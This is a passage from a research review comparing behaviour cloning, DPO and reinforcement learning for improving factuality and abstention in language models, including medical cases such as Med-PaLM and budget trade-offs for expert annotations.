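Confidence can also mislead judges, as with the annotator who prefers a full sentence about Sydney to the word "Canberra". With F-DPO, Chaduvula and colleagues try to correct such choices before training. They took preference pairs from Skywork, a general collection, and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer as factual or false. If the preferred answer was false and the rejected one factual, they swapped the two. They also had a language model insert errors into correct answers to produce more pairs with a clear factual difference.

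The method then adds a margin to the DPO loss. Let $d$ be 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one false, and 0 if both have the same label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)-\lambda d]\big)\Big]$$

The main experiments used $\lambda = 100$, which is very large. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the gap $g$ in favour of the factual answer has already reached 50, the factor $\sigma(-\beta g)$ in the ordinary DPO step is 0.7%, so that pair has almost no further effect on training. With the margin, the corresponding factor is still 99.3%, so training keeps separating the two answers almost as strongly as at the start.

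Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| | Original model | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
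| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual by this measure. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO for every model, although Gemma-2-2B was still less factual than the original model. The margin usually helped more than the swapping. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone lowered the rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%.

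These gains probably overstate the improvement in factual reliability. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and judged the results, without looking up evidence either time. Its scores correlated fairly well with human judgements on a sample (0.8), but they mix factuality with other qualities. In one published example, it gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that complied with a request to break an agency's encryption, and 9 to one that refused.

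On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts, the differences almost disappeared. Four models gave poor answers less often than their original versions and three gave them more often, but no rate changed by more than about two percentage points. TruthfulQA provides better evidence because its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. On 500 of them, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% after F-DPO and fell to 47.2% after ordinary DPO.

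### True answers the model could not have written

Correct labels ensure that the preferred answer is true, but the model may still not know the facts in it. Lin and colleagues tested this case in a pilot study with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. They trained the model to write biographies, using either the base model's own biographies or the much more accurate ones it wrote with Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The training biographies covered about 500 people, and the test covered 183 others.

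| | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with Wikipedia passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating the Wikipedia-aided biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring Wikipedia-aided biographies to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

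Imitating the better biographies made the model slightly worse, as expected from the guessing argument. Using them as the preferred answers in DPO did far more harm, producing about 11 more false claims per biography than imitation alone.

The DPO step may explain why. When both answers in a pair come from the model, the better one mostly contains claims the model can already produce, so the model can learn to choose among them. When the preferred answer draws on Wikipedia, it contains details the model lacks. The model can learn from such answers to write more details, even though it cannot supply the right ones for a new person. Training also lowers the probability of the model's own biographies, which contain what it does know. Cloning has no such effect, which may be why it did less damage.

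The pilot does not fully establish this explanation. The two sources may also differ in style, and DPO can learn any difference between them. The last two models in the table also seem to have started from different cloned policies, although those policies were only 2.2 points apart, compared with a final gap of 18.

Pairing a physician's answer with the model's own attempt creates the same kind of comparison. Such pairs can introduce correct answers that the starting policy would never have sampled, but the pilot suggests they can also teach it to invent specialist details. Ranking the model's own answers is safer but can only select facts the model already has.

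### The same preference training from two starting policies

The main FLAME experiment varied both the cloning and the preference optimisation. One starting policy was Llama-2 70B cloned on human answers to 3,200 Open Assistant prompts. The other was cloned on the FLAME mixture, in which the base model's own answers replaced the human ones for the 1,013 factual prompts. Both were also trained on examples of how to grade answers, because the model would later act as a judge.

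Each starting policy then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts and graded them for helpfulness. The best and worst answers to a prompt formed a preference pair, which gave around 18,500 pairs for ordinary DPO. A separate checker compared claims in the answers to factual prompts with Wikipedia and produced between 3,300 and 4,200 factuality pairs. Lin and colleagues discarded a factuality pair if its two answers differed much in helpfulness. During training they drew equally from both kinds of pair, so the factuality pairs had far more influence than if they had been sampled in proportion to their number.

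The table gives FActScores for biographies, with the average numbers of correct and false claims in brackets.

| | Cloned from human answers | Cloned from the mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 44.7% (21.1 / 26.8) | 49.5% (19.9 / 19.5) | 4.8 points |
| After ordinary DPO | 42.3% (24.6 / 35.0) | 46.3% (24.0 / 28.7) | 4.0 points |
| After DPO with factuality pairs | 44.9% (23.7 / 30.3) | 47.9% (25.9 / 28.5) | 3.0 points |

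The better starting policy kept most of its advantage. About seven in ten of the claims that ordinary DPO added were false, whichever policy it started from. Including the factuality pairs recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the policy cloned from human answers only returned to roughly its score before DPO.

Better factuality did not make the two final models less helpful. Each was preferred to the ordinary DPO baseline in slightly more than half of comparisons. Training on factuality pairs alone gave the policy cloned from human answers a higher FActScore, 47.1%, but its answers won only 40.8% of comparisons. Training on only one kind of judgement seems to improve one quality at the expense of the other.

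The difference between the starts shrank on biographies but grew on two other sets of factual prompts, so preference optimisation does not always reduce the effect of the start. On the factual prompts in AlpacaEval, the advantage of the mixed start grew from 2.8 points before DPO to 3.7 after DPO with factuality pairs. On FAVA, the difference grew from almost zero to 2.5 points.

The starting policy should have a lasting effect, because the closed-form solution multiplies its probabilities. In this experiment, however, the starting policy also wrote the answers in the preference pairs and judged their helpfulness, so the two runs trained on different data. A cleaner test would train both policies on the same pairs. The automatic fact checker adds uncertainty, because its ranking of answers by number of errors agreed only weakly with human annotations (a rank correlation of 0.34).

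In the comparison by Becker and colleagues, the mixed start did not help Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model. A 70-billion-parameter model probably writes more accurate training answers than one with 4 billion. Becker and colleagues did not continue with DPO, so they could not have detected an advantage that appears only after that stage, as it did on FAVA.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared different starting points for preference optimisation in only one experiment, on TruthfulQA. They first trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate factually correct demonstrations, which lowered its multiple-choice accuracy from 50.0% to 39.3%. F-DPO then raised it to 56.1%, compared with 58.5% when they skipped the imitation. Ordinary DPO reached 45.2% after imitation and 47.2% without it. Preference optimisation therefore reduced the gap caused by imitation from 10.7 points to about two, which amounts to 10 or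 12 questions. The test cannot show whether the model also lost facts that TruthfulQA does not cover.

### Three stages of OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI published versions of its open model OLMo 3 Instruct from several points in training, which allows a different comparison. Becker and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model after imitation, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. They also trained two models from the same base, one on the original Open Assistant answers and one on answers edited with Recall Rewrite, which removes claims the base model cannot recall.

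| | WildHalu: rate | Supported claims | Refusals | Biography: rate | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after imitation | 77.9% | 6,939 | 7 | 30.7% | 4,638 | 9 |
| After DPO | 76.6% | 7,566 | 25 | 45.7% | 5,230 | 200 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 7,235 | 29 | 51.8% | 4,860 | 229 |
| Open Assistant, unedited | 77.9% | 7,830 | 6 | 37.3% | 5,347 | 3 |
| Open Assistant, Recall Rewrite | 82.7% | 6,730 | 40 | 47.3% | 3,730 | 120 |

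OLMo 3 seldom refused on WildHalu at any stage, and its supported-claim rate hardly changed. DPO added correct claims but also raised the number of false claims from about 2,000 to 2,300. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of false claims back down.

The large improvement came on biographies, where refusals also rose sharply. When refusals are counted as fully supported, the FActScore rose from 34.7% after imitation to 72.4% at the end of training. When they are excluded, it rose from about 33% to 49%, which is less than half the apparent gain.

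Even the smaller gain may partly reflect which people the model refused to describe. After DPO, the FActScore for answered prompts was about 44%, some 10 points higher than after imitation. If the imitation-trained model's biographies of the newly refused people scored only about 17%, excluding them would account for the whole increase.

Greater caution cannot explain all of the improvement, though. After DPO the model wrote 191 fewer biographies but made about 600 more supported claims, so it must have given more correct information about at least some of the people it still described. Across all 500 prompts, false claims fell from roughly 10,500 to 6,200 after DPO and to 4,500 after reinforcement learning.

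The comparison shows the effect of one sequence of training but does not identify the cause, because each stage used different data and the experiment did not vary the starting policy. Recall Rewrite, which used imitation alone, achieved a higher rate on WildHalu than any of the three OLMo versions. On biographies it came between DPO and reinforcement learning, with fewer refusals but also fewer supported claims than either. Becker and colleagues did not test whether its gains would survive later training or add to the gains from that training.

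### Scoring abstentions separately

OLMo 3's refusals show why a reward should distinguish an abstention from a mistake. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards that both gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The two-outcome reward also gave −1 for an abstention, while the three-outcome reward gave 0.

They trained with GRPO. In a group of $n$ answers, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the three-outcome reward gives an abstention the advantage

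$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}} - N_{\text{correct}}}{n}$$

where $N_{\text{wrong}}$ and $N_{\text{correct}}$ count the wrong and correct answers. Training encourages the model to abstain when its wrong attempts outnumber its correct ones, and to answer in the opposite case. The group serves as a rough test of whether the chance of being right is above 50%, the confidence that justifies answering under these rewards.

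The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four question sets that it answered from memory. Imitation here means cloning short reference answers. For R-Tuning, the researchers relabelled only the questions for which none of 256 sampled answers was correct.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
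| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two outcomes | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three outcomes | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

After ordinary imitation, the model never abstained and was less accurate. Reinforcement learning with a two-outcome reward raised accuracy, but the model still never abstained. With a three-outcome reward, it abstained about as often as after R-Tuning but gave many more correct answers, so it was better at choosing when to abstain.

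R-Tuning also transferred badly. On grade-school mathematics, which the training did not cover, the R-Tuned model abstained on 91% of problems, while the model trained with three outcomes abstained on 3% and solved 85%. Wei and colleagues started all these methods from the same instruction-tuned model, so they compared imitation and reinforcement learning as alternatives and did not test using one to prepare a model for the other.

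The reward for abstaining affects how confident the model should be before it answers. If that reward is $a$, answering gives a higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values of $a$ on CRAG, the question set used in training, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
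|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining, which gave the highest score when they subtracted wrong answers from correct ones. That score gives no credit for abstentions, so it favours a reward of 0. If each abstention had counted for half a point, the reward of 0.5 would have scored higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. A developer therefore has to decide how harmful errors are before choosing the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that adjusting the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers across several models and datasets.

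Marking unknown questions in advance did not help. When Wei and colleagues also rewarded abstentions on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts, the average score with retrieval fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels becoming outdated as the model improves during training. The same problem could affect expert answers edited to match the base model's knowledge.

A reward with three outcomes can also make a weak starting policy too cautious. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the formula above always favours abstaining. *KARL* reports that such groups dominate the early signal about abstention and can push the policy into an "abstention trap", where it stops answering before it has learned which questions it could get right. A starting policy that gives correct answers more often would produce more groups that reward answering.

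*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward whose effect depends even more on the model's starting point. On short questions, a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0, so a model could earn the maximum by always abstaining. Yet after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects, and on 27.5% in GPQA, which contains difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

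The paper's explanation is that the model can earn the reward with the least change by keeping the answers it is confident about and expressing uncertainty elsewhere. The closed-form solution gives the same result if a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Correct answers and abstentions have equal rewards, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and preserves the ratio between them. A policy that starts with 30% correct answers, 60% wrong answers and 10% abstentions on a question would approach 75% correct answers and 25% abstentions as the wrong answers disappear. A policy cloned from experts who never abstained might have almost no abstentions to increase, and could continue to guess on questions it always gets wrong.

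## When only a few expert answers exist

Specialists' time is expensive, so a developer working in medicine, law or a specialised science may have only a few hundred expert answers to clone. The model may still have learned the relevant facts in pretraining. Few physicians have written training answers about high blood pressure, for example, but a large model's pretraining text covers the subject extensively, so the answers mainly have to show the model how to respond. For a rare enzyme disorder, the model may lack the facts as well, and cloning even a perfect answer can then teach it to guess.

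### How a small set changes the training

Specialist answers probably contain more facts that the model did not learn in pretraining than general answers. Kalai and colleagues' proof about facts that appear only once in pretraining text suggests this, but applying it to medicine or law is an inference. Qwen3-4B-Base could recall 79% of the claims in crowd-written general answers, and the share for a specialist's answers could be much lower.

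Developers also repeat small sets more often. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA for 15 passes over 1,000 examples, then picked a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes. Ten passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 32 make about 310 updates. A developer with 600 examples would need nearly 17 passes to make as many. The extra passes give the model time to fit the unknown facts, which is when the damage occurred in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

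*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) partly tests the effect of repeated training passes, using questions about medical images. At the highest learning rate tried for imitation, the validation score fell from 0.41 after one pass to 0.37 after two, and stayed there after three. At four lower rates, three passes scored at least as well as one. Repetition therefore did harm only when each update was large, but three passes are few, and the score does not cover facts outside the training subject.

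When only a few people write the answers, their personal habits make up a large part of what the model copies. Zhou and colleagues deliberately wrote 200 of the LIMA answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because early experiments suggested that a consistent format helped. The model would also copy unintended habits. If six physicians write 100 answers each and one never admits uncertainty, a sixth of the examples would train the model never to admit it. This too is an inference, since testing it would require comparing models trained on the same number of answers from different numbers of authors.

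Writing answers and judging them take time from the same experts. WebGPT's comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours, and few specialist projects could get that much expert time. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), which describes a medical model for images and text, saves expert time by having several other models propose answers. Medically trained annotators then check the facts and rank the candidates. As they work, they see where the models agree, which could sway them towards an error the models share.

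### Forty answers from five clinicians

Med-PaLM, a medical question-answering model from Google, is the best-known early attempt to adapt a model with very few expert answers. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes how Google built it from Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model with 540 billion parameters. To save computation and clinicians' time, the developers froze those parameters and trained only a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed before every question.

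Five clinicians wrote the training answers. They dropped questions they felt unable to answer ideally, for example because the information was not known, leaving 40 examples. The filter made sense for teaching good answers, but it removed the questions on which an expert would have shown the model how to abstain.

Nine clinicians then rated answers to 140 other questions without knowing who or what had written them. Each answer received one rating.

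| | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Shows correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Omits important information | 47.2% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

Forty answers cannot have contained all the medical knowledge needed for 140 different questions, so Flan-PaLM must already have stored most of it. The clinicians' examples got the model to use that knowledge in fuller answers. Training could not overwrite stored facts because the model's weights were frozen.

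The rise in incorrect content is about four answers out of 140, which could be chance. The paper suggests that longer answers leave more room for errors. The rating counts answers rather than claims, so it can worsen even as the share of claims that are supported rises. If Med-PaLM's answers had been twice as long with the same error rate per claim, about 30% of them would have contained an error, because $1 - (1-0.161)^2 \approx 0.30$. The paper doesn't give the count of claims needed to tell whether the error rate per claim changed. Even so, Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect content about 13 times as often as the clinicians' did.

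The same paper tested a way of abstaining that needs no expert answers. The researchers sampled 41 answers from Flan-PaLM to each multiple-choice medical exam question and withheld the final answer when too few samples agreed. Withholding 45% of the answers raised accuracy on the rest to 82.5%. In a separate test with 11 samples per question, the model answered every question and accuracy was 67.6%. A developer with very few expert answers could use this method to make a model more cautious and save the answers for other purposes, but it would not catch a misconception that all the samples share.

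### What a thousand examples transferred

LIMA is the paper usually cited in support of small training sets. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Of their 1,000 examples, they took 750 from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They curated the examples carefully, but most of the answers came from people whose expertise nobody had checked.

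Crowd workers compared answers to 300 prompts and rated LIMA's as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. A few examples could noticeably change LIMA's behaviour. Thirteen of its 1,000 training examples fully or partly refused a harmful request, and LIMA then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. This is encouraging for using a few examples to teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but the prompt doesn't reveal a gap in the model's knowledge the way it reveals a harmful request.

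In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the quality of the training answers mattered more than their number. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the model's helpfulness, as rated by ChatGPT, by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind barely changed the rating. None of these tests measured whether the claims in the model's answers were true.

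The omission matters because judges can miss factual weakness when the style is good. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) studied open models cloned on answers from commercial models such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved their style and instruction following but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the clones from the originals. This result may not hold for expert answers, since the cloned answers came from models, but it does show that favourable ratings from crowd workers, like LIMA's, are weak evidence of factual reliability.

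Later work also qualified the idea that small sets teach only format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on either the LIMA examples or 1,000 examples of a single task. Training on the task-specific examples gave far better results on grade-school mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. A thousand well-chosen answers can therefore improve a model's skill at a task as well as its style. The result does not show that they can teach the model facts about subjects they never mention.

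### Clinical tests of the second stage

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared imitation alone with imitation followed by DPO on four kinds of clinical task. They kept each training set below 5,000 examples because a single hospital could rarely collect more. Both models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, were already instruction-tuned. Each cell gives the result for the original model, then after imitation, then after DPO. $F_1$ combines the precision and recall of the labels the model assigned.

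| Task | Training examples | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary infection ($F_1$) | 300 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Open-ended medical exam questions (correct) | 4,095 | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4,500 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choosing who should reply to a patient ($F_1$) | 1,300 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
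| Judging whether a message is urgent ($F_1$) | 1,300 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

(The paper gives two values for Mistral's choice of who should reply after imitation.)

Imitation alone taught the models the rule for identifying a urinary infection, which requires both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. DPO added 7 or 8 points on the exam questions, the test closest to factual reliability, but the best model still got 60% of them wrong. The study scored answers only as right or wrong, so it does not show whether either stage made the models more willing to abstain.

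The second stage used almost no additional expert time, which is attractive when experts are scarce. Savage and colleagues reused the preferred answers from the imitation stage and paired each with a rejected answer that was easy to obtain, such as a wrong option from the original exam question. A similar arrangement worked badly in Lin and colleagues' biographies, where the preferred answers contained facts the model lacked and the rejected answers were the model's own. Using wrong exam options avoids part of that problem, and one-line answers leave little room for invented details.

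Savage and colleagues think DPO lets a model recognise more complex patterns because it learns from negative examples, but their experiment cannot confirm this. In the triage task, a rejected label is just one the physician did not choose, so it adds no medical information. The improvement may come from the different loss or from more training.

Specialists also supplied less of the data than readers might expect for a medical subject. GPT-4 generated the infection cases, and three physicians edited them. GPT-4 also wrote the preferred summaries and later graded the models' summaries. One physician labelled all the patient messages, including the test set, so the triage scores measure agreement with that physician.

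Every arm of the study used imitation. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes an arm without it, using LLaMA-2-7B on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The original model averaged 31.4%, and ordinary imitation raised this to 33.4%. DAPO, an online reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, averaged 42.3% without imitation and 40.2% after it, though imitating first helped a little on one of the three sets.

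Multiple-choice questions remove the main reason for a warm start on expert answers, because even random guessing produces correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. With four options, eight random guesses include a correct one 90% of the time. A physician's open question about a rare disease offers no options to guess from. The paper's medical fine-tuning also used 10,000 examples, far more than most groups of specialists could write.

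Developers of large medical models often make up for a shortage of expert answers by using answers from other models. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) argues that starting reinforcement learning without a warm start would risk poor convergence and inefficient exploration. Its warm start used 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical, with DeepSeek-R1 as the main source of written reasoning. A developer with 600 physicians' answers can conclude very little from a warm start of that size.

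A limited search, which did not cover law, found no medical study that varies both the number of expert answers and whether training begins with a warm start. In science, Wang and colleagues found in *OPD Before RL* that imitation before reinforcement learning raised final scores on two question sets, but the imitated answers came from a model, not experts.

### Dividing a budget in general tasks

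The closest experiments use general tasks. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. They varied the total number of training examples from 100 to 20,000 and the share used for imitation from none to all, using the rest for DPO.

With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, imitation alone did best. Above that, the best mixtures used a larger share of comparisons as the total grew. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for imitation did as well as 20,000 with three quarters. Leaving imitation out worked poorly, especially in mathematics, where the base model often gave an answer without the reasoning steps the task called for. Using 1,000 of 10,000 examples for imitation largely fixed this.

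These counts assume that an answer costs the same as a comparison, so Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated answer prices from a fifth to ten times the price of a comparison. When answers were expensive, imitation was worthwhile only at small budgets, and money beyond an initial set of answers was better spent on comparisons. Their published price for human-written answers was 50 cents to a dollar each, while K-QA's physician-written answers cost about $130 each.

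The exact split may not matter much once the set is large. Wang, Verma and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on the same four kinds of task in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026). For most tasks, more than half the range of possible splits scored within 10% of the best. That share generally grew as answers became more expensive relative to comparisons. But the main analysis excludes budgets below 5,000 examples because those results were noisy, and most specialist projects have budgets that small.

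They recommend trying five splits on a small model and using the result to choose a split for a larger one. This worked in at least 94% of their cases. It is less likely to work for factual recall, which none of the four tasks measures. A small model lacks facts that a large one has, so the same expert answers could teach the small model to guess but teach the large one only how to format its response.

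### Rubrics written by physicians

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain without writing the answer. HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, comes with rubrics written by physicians. In one, a user with a sore neck asks how to improve their posture while using a phone. Three of its criteria are:

- 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture
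- 6 points for suggesting less texting and more calls
- minus 5 points for not advising the user to seek help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse, or if numbness develops

The score is the sum of the points that apply, divided by the highest possible total. If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that only explained posture would score $(9-5)/15$, or 0.27. Adding the warning would raise it to 0.60. An answer of "I don't know" would score −0.33, because it also leaves out the warning. Training on this rubric would therefore discourage abstention unless the physician added a criterion that rewards it. An invented claim that a certain pillow cures neck strain would not lower the score, since no criterion covers pillows.

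A rubric has a large advantage over a comparison because it can score any number of new answers to the same question, so the physician doesn't have to return each time the model changes. But *ProMedical* (2026) points out that rubrics written entirely by experts are scarce, hard to produce in quantity and prone to subjectivity. The 6 points for making more calls, for example, look like one writer's preference. *ProMedical* responds by involving experts in building a larger set of 50,000 medical training examples with detailed criteria.

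### Three hundred hours of expert time

Suppose a hospital's specialists have 300 hours available. They could write 600 answers at 30 minutes each, or make 3,600 comparisons at 5 minutes each. Both times are optimistic, since K-QA's physicians took about two hours per answer and WebGPT's judges about ten minutes per comparison. The specialists could also split their time, with 100 hours for 200 answers and 200 hours for 2,400 comparisons. If a rubric takes 20 minutes, they could instead write 900 rubrics in the 300 hours, and sampling eight answers to each question would then give 7,200 scored answers per pass.

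Some of this time has to go to writing test answers that are kept out of training. Experts could write 100 of them in fifty hours. A score based on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, but without a test set the hospital could not tell when training had begun to erase facts from the model. The table does not include these fifty hours.

| | Knows the facts but not the form | Lacks the facts | Receives documents |
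|---|---|---|---|
| 600 answers | The form, probably with examples to spare | Some new facts, with a risk of guessing | The form of a cited answer |
| 3,600 comparisons | Selection, if the answers are already usable | No new facts, but possibly more abstention | Checks of claims against the text |
| 200 answers and 2,400 comparisons | The form, then selection | Examples of abstaining, then pressure to use them | Cited answers, then selection |
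| 900 rubrics | Repeated checks for omissions and listed errors | Penalties for errors the writer foresaw | Repeated checks that the answer uses the text correctly |

If the model already knows the facts, the mixture of expert answers and comparisons looks best in the blood-pressure example. Med-PaLM needed only 40 answers to produce much fuller responses, so 200 should be enough to teach the form of a good answer. Comparisons can then favour correct answers over confident mistakes. Spending everything on comparisons would be reasonable with an instruction-tuned model but risky with a base model, which might produce nothing worth comparing. Rubrics could replace the comparisons if the hospital cares most about particular omissions, such as leaving out the warning against combining an ACE inhibitor with an ARB. This recommendation rests on evidence from Med-PaLM and general tasks, since no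 clinical experiment compares these four purchases.

When the model lacks the facts, comparisons can teach it very few of them. Each one gives one yes-or-no answer, and picking one drug out of a thousand takes about ten such answers. Even with perfect judges and perfectly chosen pairs, 3,600 comparisons could convey at most about 360 such facts.

At K-QA's average of about eight statements per answer, 600 written answers contain about 4,800 statements. Cloning them all would teach the model some of these facts but also make it more likely to make up similar ones. The answers are more useful for checking the model's output. The hospital can test the model on each statement, remove the ones it gets wrong before cloning, and add abstentions for those questions. It can also use the full answers as references for a reward that scores a wrong claim below an abstention. This takes computation and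 some checking, but the specialists write each answer only once.

Rubrics can also penalise false claims, but only those the writer thinks to list. A physician can list the usual mistakes about a common disease but cannot anticipate every wrong enzyme that a model might name for a rare one.

If the system supplies documents in the prompt, such as the current guideline or the relevant statute, the model has to find the right passage, report it accurately and say when the text does not contain the answer. Expert answers for training should use only the supplied text. If a lawyer adds a case from memory, the answer may again train the model to state facts it doesn't know, which the documents were meant to make unnecessary.

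A few dozen to a few hundred cited answers may be enough for behaviour cloning. In WebGPT, each doubling of the demonstrations improved the cloned model only slightly, so going from 200 answers to 600 would probably help less than collecting 2,400 comparisons. Comparisons are also faster to make when the judge can see the source, and a careful non-specialist can make many of them.

Radiology gives some evidence for this use of preference training, with the scan taking the place of the document. According to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI, preference optimisation produced better radiology reports than imitation alone and reduced invented findings. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes a narrower case: Banerjee and colleagues used DPO, with preference pairs prepared by GPT-4, to stop a model from referring to earlier examinations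 it had never seen. A reader can often spot this error without medical training, because the model had no earlier scan to compare.

Specialists should therefore spend their time on questions that cannot be answered from the supplied text, such as whether a guideline is out of date or whether it applies to a pregnant patient.
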